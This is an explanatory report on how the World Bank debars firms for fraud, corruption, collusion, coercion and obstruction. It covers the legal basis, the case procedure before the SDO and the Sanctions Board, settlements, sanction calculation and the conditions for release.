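# World Bank debarment: how an international body sanctions firms directly, and whether an AI body could do the same

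## What gives the World Bank power to punish a company?

Debarment is a decision by the World Bank that a firm or person may not receive Bank-financed contracts, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The Bank's rulebook for these cases, *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023), bars a debarred firm from bidding for such a contract, profiting from one, or serving as a named subcontractor to the firm that wins it. The debarred firm also cannot take any further part in preparing or carrying out a project the Bank pays for. The Bank publishes the firm's name and the sanction.

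It is unusual for an international organization to punish a company directly. Such organizations mostly deal with states. A treaty binds a government, the government passes a law, and national courts apply the law to companies. If a company misbehaves, the organization can only complain to the government. The World Bank is owned by its member states and mainly lends to governments, but it sanctions companies itself. Its own staff investigate the company, and its own officials or a panel of outside judges decide the case. The Bank does not ask the company's home state for permission, and no court takes part. *The World Bank's Sanctions System* (Dubois, Fielder and colleagues, 2018), written by Bank officials, describes the system as the first of its kind among international organizations.

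### Who contracts with whom

When a government borrows from the World Bank to build a road, its own road agency plans the work, invites bids, picks a winner, signs the contract and supervises the building. All of this is the borrower's job under the Bank's *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (2025) (IPF is investment project financing, the Bank's ordinary lending for projects). Even where the Bank gives a weak agency hands-on help with its purchasing, the agency still runs the purchase. The Bank oversees the process by reviewing large or risky procurements before they go ahead and checking others afterwards.

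There are two agreements, one between the Bank and the government and another between the government's agency and the firm, so the firm has no contract with the Bank. The Regulations are written to keep the two agreements separate. The bidding documents and the signed contract determine what the agency and the firm owe each other, and no one outside the loan agreement has any claim to the loan.

The Bank controls what its loans pay for, and debarment works through that control. While evaluating bids, the agency must check every bidder against the Bank's lists of debarred and suspended firms. It may not sign a new contract with a listed firm without the Bank's clearance, and the Bank will not finance a new contract with one, so a ministry that wanted to hire a debarred builder would have to find the money elsewhere. If the agency breaks the purchasing rules, the Bank can declare "misprocurement"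 and use its remedies under the loan agreement. If corruption has tainted a contract, the Bank can cancel the part of the loan for that contract. The penalty falls on the firm, but the Bank needs the borrower to comply, and the borrower has a reason to because it wants the loan.

A lot of money is at stake. The World Bank has committed $250 billion to active investment projects, according to its procurement slides (World Bank, 2026), and borrowers use the Regulations in more than 170 countries.

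### The chain of consent

The Bank's power to punish a firm begins with a treaty, its Articles of Agreement, which requires the Bank to make arrangements to ensure that borrowers use each loan only for its intended purpose, with attention to economy and efficiency. Bank lawyers call this the fiduciary duty. The provision does not refer to debarment, but about fifty years later the Bank inferred that power from it, reasoning that an institution with a duty to protect its money may keep dishonest firms away from that money. The same reasoning limits the power. In a 2011 information note, the Bank explained that it had not claimed authority to debar a firm for misusing other lenders' money in the same project, or for wrongs such as tax evasion that do not affect the Bank's own loans.

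The World Bank's loan agreement incorporates its Procurement Regulations and its Anti-Corruption Guidelines. The Guidelines, which the Bank last reissued in 2016, define the forbidden conduct and establish the Bank's right to sanction those who engage in it. A government that signs for a loan therefore accepts in advance that the Bank may sanction firms working on the government's own project.

The borrowing state consents directly. If a French company bids to build a Bank-financed road in Ghana, Ghana has signed an agreement with the Bank and France has not. France has consented only indirectly, as a member of the Bank, whose Executive Directors approved the sanctions system on the members' behalf in 2004 and 2006. The Bank does not ask for France's consent again when a case arises.

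The rules pass from the loan agreement into the bidding documents. The Regulations require the borrower to apply the Guidelines, including the Bank's rights to inspect, audit and sanction, and a standard text on fraud and corruption applies those terms to bidders. A borrower in Bhutan reproduced the World Bank's *Fraud and Corruption* (2025) text with the instruction that the section "shall not be modified". The text covers bidders, contractors, suppliers, consultants and subcontractors, along with their staff and their agents, "whether declared or not", so it includes middlemen whom nobody mentioned in the bid.

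The last part of the Bank's power comes from the firm's consent. By bidding on those terms, the firm accepts that the Bank may look at its bid and contract records and sanction it for misconduct.

According to the Bank's information note, the Bank does not need a firm's consent to sanction it. Its authority comes from the fact that its guidelines apply to the project, regardless of what the borrower and the firm have agreed or whether they have an agreement at all. Dubois and colleagues add that the Bank need not have given a party prior notice of the rules, so a subcontractor who never saw the clause can still be debarred.

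That position is more reasonable than it sounds, at least for the core of the sanction. No firm has a right to be paid from the Bank's loans, and a lender can decline to fund a supplier without the supplier's agreement. But control over its own money doesn't give the Bank a right to inspect a firm's records, so it needs the clause in the bidding papers to conduct audits.

Publication is harder to justify as a simple refusal to pay, because a public finding of fraud can hurt a firm with customers who have nothing to do with the Bank. The World Bank's *Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions Among Multilateral Development Banks* (2010), a paper from management to the Executive Directors, identified publication as the step most likely to provoke a lawsuit. It also suggested wording for the bidding documents by which bidders would consent to other development banks enforcing a debarment, partly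 to reduce legal risk. The consent clauses are therefore partly a basis for the Bank's power and partly a defence against lawsuits.

### The five sanctionable practices

The Bank does not punish bad conduct in general. It punishes five kinds, which it calls sanctionable practices. Other development banks share its definitions of the first four below, which they agreed in 2006. Obstruction is the Bank's own addition. Three American procurement lawyers, Roberts, Howard and Lee (2015), in *Two Systems, Two Types of Risk*, set out the wording, which comes to this:

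- Corruption is offering, giving, receiving or soliciting anything of value in order to influence someone improperly. In February 2015 the Bank debarred a contractor for a year over payments to government officials on two projects in Vietnam.
- Fraud is misleading someone, knowingly or recklessly, to gain a benefit or escape an obligation. A supplier might submit a forged letter from a manufacturer, for instance.
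- Collusion is an arrangement between two or more parties for an improper purpose, as when rival bidders agree beforehand which of them will win.
- Coercion is harming or threatening a person or their property in order to influence someone improperly. A bidder who threatens a competitor until it withdraws has done this.
- Obstruction is deliberately impeding an investigation or blocking the Bank's right to audit. Shredding invoices before the investigators arrive would qualify.

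Most of the work concerns fraud, though corruption gets more public attention. Roberts and colleagues report that fraud accounted for about 86 percent of the cases and settlements handled by the Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment, where cases get their first ruling. This is partly because fraud costs little to investigate and prove. An investigator can find a forged certificate in the bid file and call the supposed issuer, whereas bribes leave less paper evidence. The office also argues that fraud deserves the emphasis because a contractor that lies about its qualifications may well deliver defective goods.

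The definitions are broad. They have been applied to firms that submitted false timesheets and firms that put a person's résumé into a proposal without proper permission. A firm can also be punished for misconduct that fails. In one case from Sierra Leone, a company bid to supply 28 off-road motorcycles to a Bank-financed project and included a fraudulent manufacturer's authorization. The buyer disqualified the bid. The company argued that it was itself a victim because it had got the document from a broker it trusted. The Sanctions Board, which decides contested cases, found that this story had changed over time and did not believe it. It debarred the company and its affiliates for at least three years.

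### Why the Bank calls the system administrative

The World Bank describes this process as "administrative," as opposed to criminal. The Bank decides under its own rules who may work on the projects it funds, whereas a criminal court decides guilt under a state's law and can send people to prison. National law does not bind the Bank in these decisions, though Bank officials may look to it for guidance on a hard question.

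The Bank can issue a letter of reprimand, let a firm stay eligible as long as it meets certain conditions, or debar it, with or without conditions for its return. It can also order restitution. Its sanctions do not include fines, and it cannot imprison anyone or seize property. Restitution is the closest to a fine, but the World Bank (2010) acknowledged that it had never imposed it, largely because it had no clear criteria for deciding how much a firm should repay or to whom. The Bank can make repayment a condition for ending a debarment. A firm that refuses to pay then stays debarred, but the Bank cannot seize the money.

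The Bank's ability to gather evidence has the same weakness. Its investigators can ask a reluctant witness to testify, but unlike prosecutors, they can't get a court to order it. If a firm blocks an audit it agreed to in its bid, the Bank can treat the refusal as obstruction and debar the firm for that alone. That is a serious threat to a company that depends on development contracts, but hardly one to a retired official or a subcontractor with no plans to work on a Bank project again. Governments, which have powers the Bank lacks, remain free to act under their own laws whatever the Bank decides, and the Bank may pass its evidence to their prosecutors.

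The Bank's tools are administrative, but they are also meant to punish, as the comparison that Roberts and colleagues draw with the United States helps show. The American government's stated aim in debarring contractors is to protect itself from unsuitable business partners, not to punish them, so a contractor that did something wrong can escape debarment by showing that it is responsible now. Under the Bank's system, some sanction follows once the evidence makes it more likely than not that the firm did what the Bank alleges, and reform or "genuine remorse" can only reduce it. The Bank's own procedures give deterrence as a purpose alongside the protection of funds. A penalty imposed for past misconduct, partly to deter others, is a punishment in the ordinary sense of the word.

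### From the "cancer of corruption" to a two-tier system

For most of its history, the Bank did not sanction companies. Its Articles forbid it to interfere in members' politics, and for decades development lenders tended to treat corruption as either a political matter or a minor cost of doing business. Several rich countries let their companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Attitudes shifted in the 1990s. In July 1996 the Executive Directors received a paper that first laid out a sanctions process, and that October the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, urged the Bank to deal with the "cancer of corruption" in a speech that people in the field still cite. According to the Bank's official timeline, a Sanctions Committee was in place from 1998. Its members were senior Bank staff, who recommended penalties to the president for a final decision. By 2002 the Bank had concluded only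 18 cases and debarred 74 firms and individuals. After an outside review that year, the Executive Directors approved a new system in 2004, in which one official makes a first decision and a separate board hears any firm that contests it. This two-tier system began work in 2007, and the new board imposed its first sanction in June 2008.

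## How does a case move from complaint to decision?

The two-tier system divides a case among three offices. The Integrity Vice Presidency (INT), a unit of the Bank, investigates complaints and brings the accusation. The Suspension and Debarment Officer (SDO), appointed by the Bank's president, reviews the evidence and makes the first decision. A firm that disagrees can take its case to the Sanctions Board, where judges from outside the Bank consider it anew and make the final decision. About four in five of the firms sanctioned since the system began never got as far as the Board, because they either did not contest the SDO's decision or settled with INT.

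The World Bank's sanctions procedures (November 2023 version) set the deadlines and the standards of evidence. The latest caseload figures are for fiscal year 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025). The Bank published its report on that year in December 2025, according to the World Bank Sanctions Board's newsletter, *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026). In late August 2026, it was still the newest report on the Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* web page.

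### Complaints and screening

A case usually starts with a complaint. A losing bidder might report that the winner forged a certificate, for example. INT also investigates the Bank's own staff and the vendors that supply the Bank itself, as the World Bank (2026) noted when it appointed Maria Thestrup to head the unit, so it uses the word "external" for investigations of firms and people outside the Bank. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the annual report, gives INT's workload for two years:

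| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 4,984 | 4,268 |
| Actionable complaints | 354 | 371 |
| External investigations opened | 56 | 65 |
| External investigations completed | 61 | 54 |
| Sanctions cases submitted | 13 | 19 |
| Settlements submitted | 14 | 20 |

Screening removes far more complaints than any later stage. In fiscal 2025 INT treated about 9 percent of complaints as actionable and opened one external investigation for every 66 it received. Many complaints presumably fail because they have nothing to do with the Bank's money or with the five sanctionable practices, so INT could not bring a sanctions case even if they were true. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how much misconduct there is, since complaints fell by 716 between the two years while actionable ones rose by 17. The rows do not follow a single set of cases, because an investigation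 opened in one year may produce an accusation in the next.

Mayer Brown also reports 19 settlements in fiscal 2025. The difference may come from one settlement at the International Finance Corporation, the Bank Group's lender to private companies, which has its own first-tier official instead of the SDO.

### The investigation and the audit

The procedures set no deadline for finishing an ordinary investigation, but the SDO must close any case that INT submits more than ten years after the misconduct or the completion of the contract. Which of the two dates counts depends on the edition of the Bank's rules that applies to the project.

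A forged document is usually in the bid file, but evidence of a bribe is more likely to be in the firm's own accounts, and INT has to use the audit clause to see those. If the firm refuses access, INT can accuse it of obstruction.

A third of the cases and settlements that reached the SDO's office in fiscal 2025 included an allegation of obstruction, according to Mayer Brown, compared with 64 percent for fraud, 36 percent for collusion and 28 percent for corruption. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one case can include several allegations. Fraud is still the most common charge, but its share is lower than the roughly 86 percent that Roberts and colleagues reported a decade earlier.

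The World Bank sometimes debars a firm for obstruction alone. Its *Sanctions System Data Companion* for fiscal 2025 lists one such firm, Grand Motors LLC in Azerbaijan, which did not contest the case and was debarred for at least two years and eight months. Two other firms sanctioned that year for fraud on projects in Azerbaijan got a minimum of two years each. Refusing to cooperate is therefore not a safe way to avoid a fraud charge, although a Chinese construction company, also debarred for obstruction alone, got only a year and a half.

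When INT submits a case, it must include any relevant material it has that tends to clear the firm or reduce its blame. If such material turns up later, INT must hand that over too.

INT can also ask the SDO to suspend a firm during an investigation. INT must show that it already has enough evidence to support a finding of misconduct, and that it will very probably finish the investigation and submit a full case within a year. The SDO must agree that the evidence is sufficient and think the conduct serious enough for a debarment of at least two years. The firm then has 30 days to object in writing, and the SDO has another 30 to decide whether to withdraw the suspension. An early suspension lasts six months, and INT can ask for up to six more. If INT has not submitted its case by the end of that period, the suspension ends automatically.

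### The first decision

When INT believes it has a case, it sends the SDO a Statement of Accusations and Evidence. The statement names the respondent (the Bank's term for the accused firm or person) and any affiliated companies INT wants sanctioned too. It specifies the alleged practices, summarizes the facts and includes the evidence.

The SDO then decides whether there is "sufficient evidence", which the World Bank defines as enough to support a reasonable belief that the respondent more likely than not committed a sanctionable practice. At this point the SDO has normally heard only from INT. This test is slightly easier to meet than the one the Sanctions Board applies later, because the SDO only has to find that a reasonable person could believe the accusation on the evidence in the file, while the Board hears both sides and decides whether the accusation is probably true.

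The procedures give the SDO no deadline for this review. If the evidence is sufficient, the SDO chooses a sanction to recommend and issues a Notice of Sanctions Proceedings. Otherwise, it returns the case to INT, as it did with several cases in fiscal 2025. The SDO reviewed 20 cases that year, including some from the year before, and issued 13 notices, by Mayer Brown's count. The gap suggests that the SDO does not automatically accept INT's accusations, though it is not an exact rejection rate because some reviews may have continued into the next year.

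### The notice and the suspension

The notice formally states the Bank's accusations against the respondent. It includes INT's full Statement, except for any evidence the SDO has agreed to withhold (the grounds for withholding evidence raise questions of fairness covered later). It also gives the SDO's recommended sanction and explains how to contest it.

If the SDO recommends a minimum debarment of more than six months, the notice also temporarily suspends the respondent. The suspension has the same effect as debarment and lasts until the case is over. The Bank posts the firm's name on Client Connection, its website for borrowers. In fiscal 2025 the SDO suspended 16 firms and two individuals.

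The suspension starts when the SDO gives the notice to the post or a courier, but the firm's time to answer starts only on delivery. A firm can therefore be ineligible for some days before it knows there is a case against it. If INT cannot find a current address after a reasonable effort, the Bank leaves a sealed letter at the last known one, and that counts as delivery. If there is no known address, the Bank posts a public notice on its website for at least 30 days and treats the last of those days as the delivery date. These rules stop a firm from escaping a case by refusing its mail, but they also mean that some respondents may lose by default without reading the accusation.

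Both sides must keep the file confidential. The respondent can show it to its lawyers or produce it when a court or the law requires. If the respondent discusses the evidence with anyone else, the Bank can increase the sanction or bring a new case over the leak.

### Thirty days to explain, ninety to appeal

Within 30 days of receiving the notice, the respondent can send the SDO an Explanation, a written argument of up to 20 pages, with evidence attached, for dropping the case or reducing the sanction. The SDO then has 30 days to consider it, and can lift the suspension, recommend a lighter sanction or withdraw the notice. To withdraw it, the SDO must find a "manifest error" or some other clear reason to think the evidence insufficient, so a merely plausible defence is not enough. INT can resubmit a withdrawn case with new information.

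Most respondents do not use this opportunity. Between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2025, the SDO's office received 195 Explanations, while 446 respondents sent none, according to the World Bank's data. The SDO left the recommended sanction unchanged in 151 cases, reduced it in 40 (about one in five) and closed the case in 4 (about one in fifty). Respondents with a stronger defense are presumably more likely to write, so those who stayed silent would probably have had worse odds. Still, an Explanation takes little effort to prepare compared with an appeal, and a firm whose Explanation fails can still appeal.

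To appeal, the respondent must file a Response with the Sanctions Board within 90 days of receiving the notice. The 90 days include the 30 allowed for the Explanation, so a firm that waits for the SDO's answer may have only about a month left to prepare its appeal. The Board's chair can allow more time. The respondent can deny everything, or admit some or all of the accusations and argue only about the sanction.

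If the respondent does not appeal within 90 days, the SDO's recommended sanction takes effect immediately, without a further hearing or vote. In fiscal 2025 the deadline passed for 15 respondents, 12 of whom had not appealed. Mayer Brown reports that the appeal rate averaged 21 percent over the five years to fiscal 2025.

### Before the Sanctions Board

The Sanctions Board has seven external judges, and the World Bank (2025) describes it as an independent administrative tribunal. It considers the evidence for itself, whereas many appeal courts would check whether the SDO had made a mistake. It can impose a heavier or lighter sanction than the SDO recommended, or none, and Mayer Brown notes that it has often chosen shorter debarments.

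INT has 30 days after receiving the Response to file a written Reply. If important new evidence turns up after the deadlines, the chair may let either side add it. All submissions must be in English, but exhibits can stay in their original language if the side submitting them translates the relevant parts.

The Board holds a hearing if either side asks for one or the chair wants one. Otherwise it decides from the written record. Hearings are closed to the public and fairly informal. INT speaks first, then the respondent or its lawyer, and INT may reply. The two sides can argue only from evidence they have already filed. They cannot call or cross-examine witnesses, but the judges may summon and question them. The judges also question the two sides, and may count a refusal to answer against the side that refuses.

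Formal rules of evidence do not apply. The Board can consider hearsay and decide how much weight to give it, and it can infer what a firm knew or intended from the circumstances. If a bid contains a forged bank guarantee, for instance, the Board could look at who prepared the bid and who stood to benefit, and conclude that the firm knew, even if INT has no confession or email ordering the forgery.

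INT must show that the respondent more likely than not committed the misconduct. This is roughly the standard in American civil suits and much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If INT meets it, the burden shifts to the respondent to show that its conduct more likely than not did not amount to a sanctionable practice. The World Bank's rules conflict when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the respondent has not met its burden, but another clause requires the Board to end any case in which misconduct is not more likely than not. Exact ties must be rare, so the conflict probably matters little. The shift in burden matters more in ordinary cases, where a firm that answers solid evidence with a bare denial will lose.

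The Board issues a written decision with the facts and its reasons, and the Bank publishes the full text. The decision takes effect immediately and no one can appeal it. The Board can reconsider its decision in rare cases, for example because of a clerical error or decisive new evidence. If the respondent wins, its suspension ends, though INT may bring a new accusation based on evidence it did not have before, as long as the ten years have not run out.

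An appeal takes about 10 months on average. According to World Bank data for fiscal 2016 through fiscal 2025, the Board closed the file to new material an average of 5.9 months after the appeal and issued its decision 4.3 months later. Cases with a hearing took about 11 months because the file stayed open longer (7.6 months on average), although the judges then decided slightly faster (3.7 months). A firm that takes its full 90 days to appeal can therefore expect to wait about 13 months from the notice to the decision, usually while suspended. The Board can take time already spent under suspension into account when it sets a sanction, but this doesn't help a firm that wins its appeal.

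### Settlement

INT and a respondent can settle at any time until the Sanctions Board decides, even before INT has submitted a case. If proceedings have begun, the two sides can jointly ask the SDO for a pause to negotiate. The SDO grants it as a matter of course, for 60 days at first and 90 at most, and all deadlines stop running during the pause.

The two sides then send the signed agreement to the SDO, who checks that the sanction does not plainly break the Bank's rules on sanctions and that the respondent signed freely and understood the terms. The SDO cannot change the agreement. If the agreement passes both checks, the SDO imposes the agreed sanction. Otherwise, the agreement no longer binds either side. Some settlements pause the case while the respondent meets certain conditions. The case closes if the respondent meets them and resumes where it stopped if the respondent breaks them.

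Respondents settle to get a lighter and more predictable outcome. The Bank's rules list settlement as a mitigating factor. A firm that settles before the SDO issues a notice also avoids the suspension that usually accompanies it, and has some say over the conditions it must meet. Settling also brings less publicity. The Bank must publish the full text of the SDO's uncontested decisions and the Board's rulings, but for a settlement the procedures require only the respondent's name and the sanction.

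The sanctions of fiscal 2025 fit this pattern. All 12 respondents that did not contest their cases were debarred, while four of the 20 that settled remained eligible on conditions. One of the four, IQVIA Consulting and Information Services India, settled a fraud case and agreed to pay $200,000 in restitution, a remedy the Bank had never used as of 2010. Among the debarred respondents, the median minimum term was 21 months for those that settled and 28 months for those that did not contest. The groups are small and the misconduct varied, so settling may not account for the whole difference. Settling also doesn't guarantee a short sanction. The longest minimum term the Bank itself imposed that year, five years and five months, was in a settlement with an Indonesian consultancy over fraud, corruption and obstruction.

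INT gains certainty because it no longer has to prove its case to seven judges who might disagree, and it can use the time for other investigations. It may also get evidence it has no power to demand. Cooperation is another mitigating factor, so a firm hoping for leniency has a reason to open its files and name others who took part.

The drawback for the firm is that INT, which accused it, usually also decides whether it has complied with the agreement. The firm can challenge that decision before the Sanctions Board, but the Board will overturn it only for an "abuse of discretion", meaning that INT acted arbitrarily, got an important fact wrong or seriously broke the procedure. Such challenges are rare. In the ten years to fiscal 2025, the Board decided six cases of any kind outside the regular appeals.

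Firms can also report their own misconduct under the Bank's Voluntary Disclosure Program, which began in 2006. The Bank protects the confidentiality of firms that take part. But a firm that breaks one of the program's main terms faces a mandatory ten-year debarment, which neither the SDO nor the Board can shorten.

### How the cases end

From fiscal 2007 to fiscal 2025, the Bank sanctioned 850 respondents in its public-sector projects. Half of them, 425, did not contest the SDO's decision, so the only person who ruled on the evidence in their cases was a Bank official working from a written file. Another 263 settled, and the Sanctions Board sanctioned the remaining 162.

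Some of the firms that did not appeal may have had no defence worth the legal fees, which a respondent must pay even if it wins. Others may not have wanted any more Bank-financed work, or may never have opened the notice. The totals do not separate these groups, so not appealing is weak evidence that a firm accepted the finding.

The figure of 162 also leaves out everyone the Board cleared. In fiscal 2025 the Board issued two decisions, both after hearings, and sanctioned no one. It found two firms and one individual not liable for the fraud or corruption that INT alleged in projects in China, Afghanistan and Kazakhstan. Two decisions are too few to show that appeals usually succeed, and the Board has since ruled for INT. In March 2026 it debarred Aktif Elektroteknik, a Turkish engineering company, for at least 15 months over undisclosed payments to public officials, according to Willkie's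 *World Bank debars Turkish engineering company for corrupt and fraudulent practices* (2026).

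## How long is a firm shut out, and how does it get back in?

Aktif Elektroteknik's 15 months are a minimum, like most of the terms the World Bank announces. After that, the firm stays debarred until it convinces the Bank that it has reformed. The Integrity Compliance Office (ICO), which monitors sanctioned firms, decides whether it has met its conditions for release.

The choice of sanction follows the World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024), which took effect on October 31, 2024. The guidelines describe sanctions as a way to exact a "price" for misconduct, and count the cost of meeting the conditions as part of that price.

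### The available sanctions

The Bank can choose from six sanctions and can combine them:

- A letter of reprimand is a public letter for minor or isolated misconduct. It might go to a junior employee who played a small part, or to a parent company that failed to supervise a subsidiary.
- Conditional non-debarment leaves the firm eligible while it carries out reforms. The World Bank (2025) reached a settlement of this kind with Stichting Cordaid, a Dutch foundation that approved subsidy payments to health centers in the Central African Republic. Cordaid had misrepresented one center as meeting the project's criteria after a change of operator meant that it no longer did.
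- Debarment for a fixed term ends automatically. It suits cases where conditions would add little, for example because the employee responsible has left or the term is too short for the firm to complete any reforms.
- Debarment with conditional release is the standard sanction. It ends only after the minimum term and once the firm has met its conditions.
- Indefinite debarment is for severe misconduct by someone the Bank has no reasonable hope of reforming. The Bank expects to use it mostly against individuals, companies that they closely hold, and shell companies.
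- Restitution is for exceptional cases, such as fraud in carrying out a contract where the Bank can calculate how much the firm owes the borrower or the project.

Debarment with conditional release is the standard sanction. According to World Bank data, all 28 debarments that the Bank itself imposed in fiscal 2025 took this form.

A sanction can also change form partway through. In December 2025 the World Bank (2025) announced a 24-month settlement with Kontrolmatik, a Turkish engineering company, over fraud and obstruction. Kontrolmatik is debarred for the first 12 months. If it has met its conditions by then, it becomes eligible again for the remaining 12, as long as it keeps to the settlement. Otherwise the debarment continues.

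### Calculating the term

The starting point is three years of debarment with conditional release, for every respondent and every kind of misconduct. A forged certificate and a bribe to a minister both start there. The decision-maker then adds years for aggravating factors and takes off a percentage for mitigating ones:

| Factor | Suggested change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Add 1 to 5 years | Repeated or elaborate misconduct, a leading role in it, involvement of senior managers or public officials |
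| Harm | Add 1 to 5 years | Danger to the public, bad workmanship, delays, financial loss |
| Interference with the investigation | Add 1 to 3 years | Destroying evidence, lying to investigators, threatening or paying witnesses |
| Breach of confidentiality | Add 1 to 3 years | Leaking material from the case |
| Past misconduct | Add 1 to 10 years | An earlier sanction by the World Bank or certain other development banks |
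| Minor role | Take off up to 25% | A peripheral part, or no involvement by anyone with decision-making authority |
| Undue pressure | Take off up to 25% | Threats from an official or a superior |
| Voluntary corrective action | Take off up to 50% | Disciplining staff, building a compliance program, repaying money |
| Passage of time | Take off up to 50% | A long delay that affects fairness or the firm's responsibility |
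| Cooperation | Take off up to 50% | Helping investigators, admitting responsibility, refraining from bidding |

The Bank added the confidentiality and pressure factors in 2024, according to *World Bank Group updates sanctions framework for first time*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Bank also narrowed the factor for past misconduct to exclude findings by national authorities, so a firm's bribery conviction in its home country no longer counts against it under this factor.

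Some of the factors overlap with the offenses. Bribing a public official necessarily involves an official, so adding years for that involvement arguably punishes the same fact twice. The Bank answers that the factor will typically not apply if the official started the scheme. Hogan Lovells would have preferred a clear rule against applying the factor whenever the offense requires an official.

Interference similarly overlaps with obstruction, which is itself a sanctionable practice. Hogan Lovells reports that an obstruction charge typically survives only if no other charge does, and otherwise becomes an aggravating factor. Fiscal 2025 does not fit this pattern very well, since the Bank sanctioned three firms that year for obstruction together with other practices.

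If a firm has committed several distinct offenses, the decision-maker can sanction each one separately and add up the results. Two offenses at the three-year baseline would add up to six years. Treating them as a single offense with an increase for repetition would give four to eight years, so neither method is always harsher.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a builder forges a certificate of experience to win a road contract, and its managing director knows about it. When INT asks for records, an employee deletes some emails. The owners then hire lawyers to investigate, give INT the results and admit everything. By the time of the decision, the firm has been suspended for 10 months.

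| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 years |
| Add 2 years for management's role | 5 years |
| Add 1 year for interference | 6 years |
| Take off 50% for cooperation | 3 years |
| Credit 10 months of suspension | 2 years and 2 months |

Two of these steps involve assumptions. The Sanctioning Guidelines do not specify whether a percentage reduction comes off the running total or only off the baseline. Taking it off the total seems the more natural reading, but taking it off the baseline would leave this firm with a minimum of three years and eight months. The decision-maker must also consider time already spent under suspension, but no rule grants a month of credit for each month served, so the firm might get less than the full 10 months.

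Decision-makers may also depart from any of these values to reach a proportionate sanction, and the World Bank warns against choosing sanctions mechanically. For example, a panel might well refuse the maximum discount to a firm that had deleted emails.

The three-year baseline is a starting point, and the final minimum usually differs. Of the 28 debarments in fiscal 2025, 21 had a minimum below three years, six had a longer one, and one had exactly three years. The shortest was 15 months, 58 percent below the baseline. No single mitigating factor allows a reduction that large, so the Bank must have combined discounts, credited time under suspension, or departed from the suggested values.

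### The GenKey case

In July 2025 the World Bank (2025) debarred GenKey Solutions, a Dutch company, for at least 18 months under a settlement. GenKey had worked on a project in Liberia to build a basic welfare system and support the incomes of very poor households that were short of food. It failed to disclose commissions it had paid, or was going to pay, to an agent in connection with its contract.

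The Bank found that GenKey had acted recklessly because its internal controls and supervision were inadequate. Reckless concealment counts as fraud under the Bank's definition. GenKey accepted responsibility, and the Bank did not accuse it of bribery.

The World Bank gave four reasons for shortening the term: GenKey's compliance program, its cooperation, its acceptance of responsibility, and its promise not to seek more Bank-financed contracts. A debarred firm cannot win such contracts anyway, so the promise restricts a firm only if it takes effect before the debarment does.

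To be released from debarment, GenKey must put in place compliance measures that meet the Bank's standards, and it must keep cooperating with INT. Other development banks enforce only debarments of more than a year, so GenKey's 18-month term is long enough for them to enforce.

### Applying for release

Soon after the Bank imposes a sanction with conditions, the ICO contacts the firm and explains what it must do. The usual condition is a compliance program, a set of internal rules and checks to prevent misconduct. The firm may also have to discipline or dismiss the people responsible. A sanctioned individual may have to complete ethics training instead.

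The ICO is part of INT, the unit that accused the firm, though Hogan Lovells describes the ICO as operationally independent. The World Bank procedures allow the ICO to demand regular reports from a sanctioned firm, inspect the firm's books, and require outside audits or an independent monitor.

A firm can apply for release from 120 days before its minimum term ends. If GenKey's minimum term began when the Bank announced it, it runs to about January 2027, so the company could have applied from about September 2026. The application must describe the firm's compliance program and what the firm has done about the original misconduct. It must also disclose any further misconduct the firm has found, any debarment by another international lender, and any court or regulatory decision against the firm for similar conduct.

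The ICO starts its review within 30 days and may check the firm's claims against its records. It must decide "as soon as practicable," but has no fixed deadline. A firm that has met every requirement can therefore remain debarred past its minimum term while it waits for a decision.

A firm that finishes its reforms early must still serve its full minimum term unless the original decision allowed for a reduction. The World Bank suggests such an allowance for minimums of more than 10 years, where the decision-maker can let the firm apply for release after 10 years.

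If the ICO finds that a firm has not met its conditions, it gives written reasons and extends the debarment by up to a year. The firm can then apply again. The procedures set no limit on the number of extensions, so a firm with a short minimum debarment can stay debarred for a very long time. A firm under conditional non-debarment is debarred automatically if it fails its conditions.

The firm has 30 days to challenge a refusal before the Sanctions Board, which has 90 days to decide. The Board applies the same "abuse of discretion" test as in disputes over settlements. If the firm wins, its conditions count as met. A firm that never applied, or that refused to let the ICO check its claims, has no right to a review.

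### The 2025 compliance standards

The ICO judges compliance programs against the World Bank's *Integrity Compliance Guidelines* (2025), which the Bank revised in November 2025 for the first time since 2010. The revision expanded them from 11 items to 28 (Kang and Little, 2025, *World Bank Group Publishes 2025 Version of Integrity Compliance Guidelines*). Thirteen are core principles, such as management's responsibility for the program, and 15 are internal controls, such as limits on gifts.

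Several of the standards address the kinds of misconduct most common in the Bank's cases. Most cases involve fraud, often in a bid, so the firm should verify the claims in its bids and consider separating the people who win business from those who approve proposals. To prevent a repeat of what happened at GenKey, it should pay agents only for legitimate services, through proper channels, and record the payments. It should also vet business partners before hiring them and write audit rights into their contracts.

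Other standards concern how the firm runs the program. A senior officer with direct access to the board should be in charge. The firm should reassess its risks regularly, ideally every year, and staff should certify in writing at least once a year that they have followed the rules and reported any misconduct. If the firm buys another company, it should bring the new subsidiary into the program. If the firm uses a chatbot to advise staff on compliance, the answers must be accurate and confidential, and the chatbot must remind users of their duty to report misconduct.

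The World Bank expects the firm to carry out its compliance program in good faith, test it and keep it up to date, not just adopt the right documents. That makes the ICO's job harder, because a change in how people behave is more difficult to check than a written policy.

The standards are also more flexible than some lawyers' summaries suggest. *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines*, by Eastwood, Weichbrodt and colleagues, tells companies that contracts for acquisitions involving Bank-financed work are expected to include ways to adjust the deal or exit if serious problems emerge. The Bank itself says that a buyer "may consider" reserving a right to exit. The Bank intends the standards to fit firms of all sizes, and a supplier with 12 employees presumably does not need as elaborate a compliance program as a multinational. But this flexibility leaves the ICO a lot of discretion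 and makes it harder for a small firm to know in advance how much will satisfy it.

### How many firms return

In fiscal 2025 the ICO dealt with 101 sanctioned parties and released 18 of them, according to Mayer Brown. Many of the 101 were presumably still serving their minimum terms, so the share released is not a pass rate. More firms and individuals entered the process than left it, as the ICO also sent notices to 31 newly sanctioned parties that year.

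Of the respondents that the Sanctions Board has sanctioned since it was created, 39 percent have regained eligibility. This figure leaves out the much larger number who settled or did not contest their cases. Firms that settled might return more often because they have already agreed to their conditions, while firms that ignored the accusation may well ignore the ICO too. Not all of the other 61 percent failed to reform. Some were sanctioned recently and have not finished their minimum terms, and others may have closed or lost interest in Bank-financed work.

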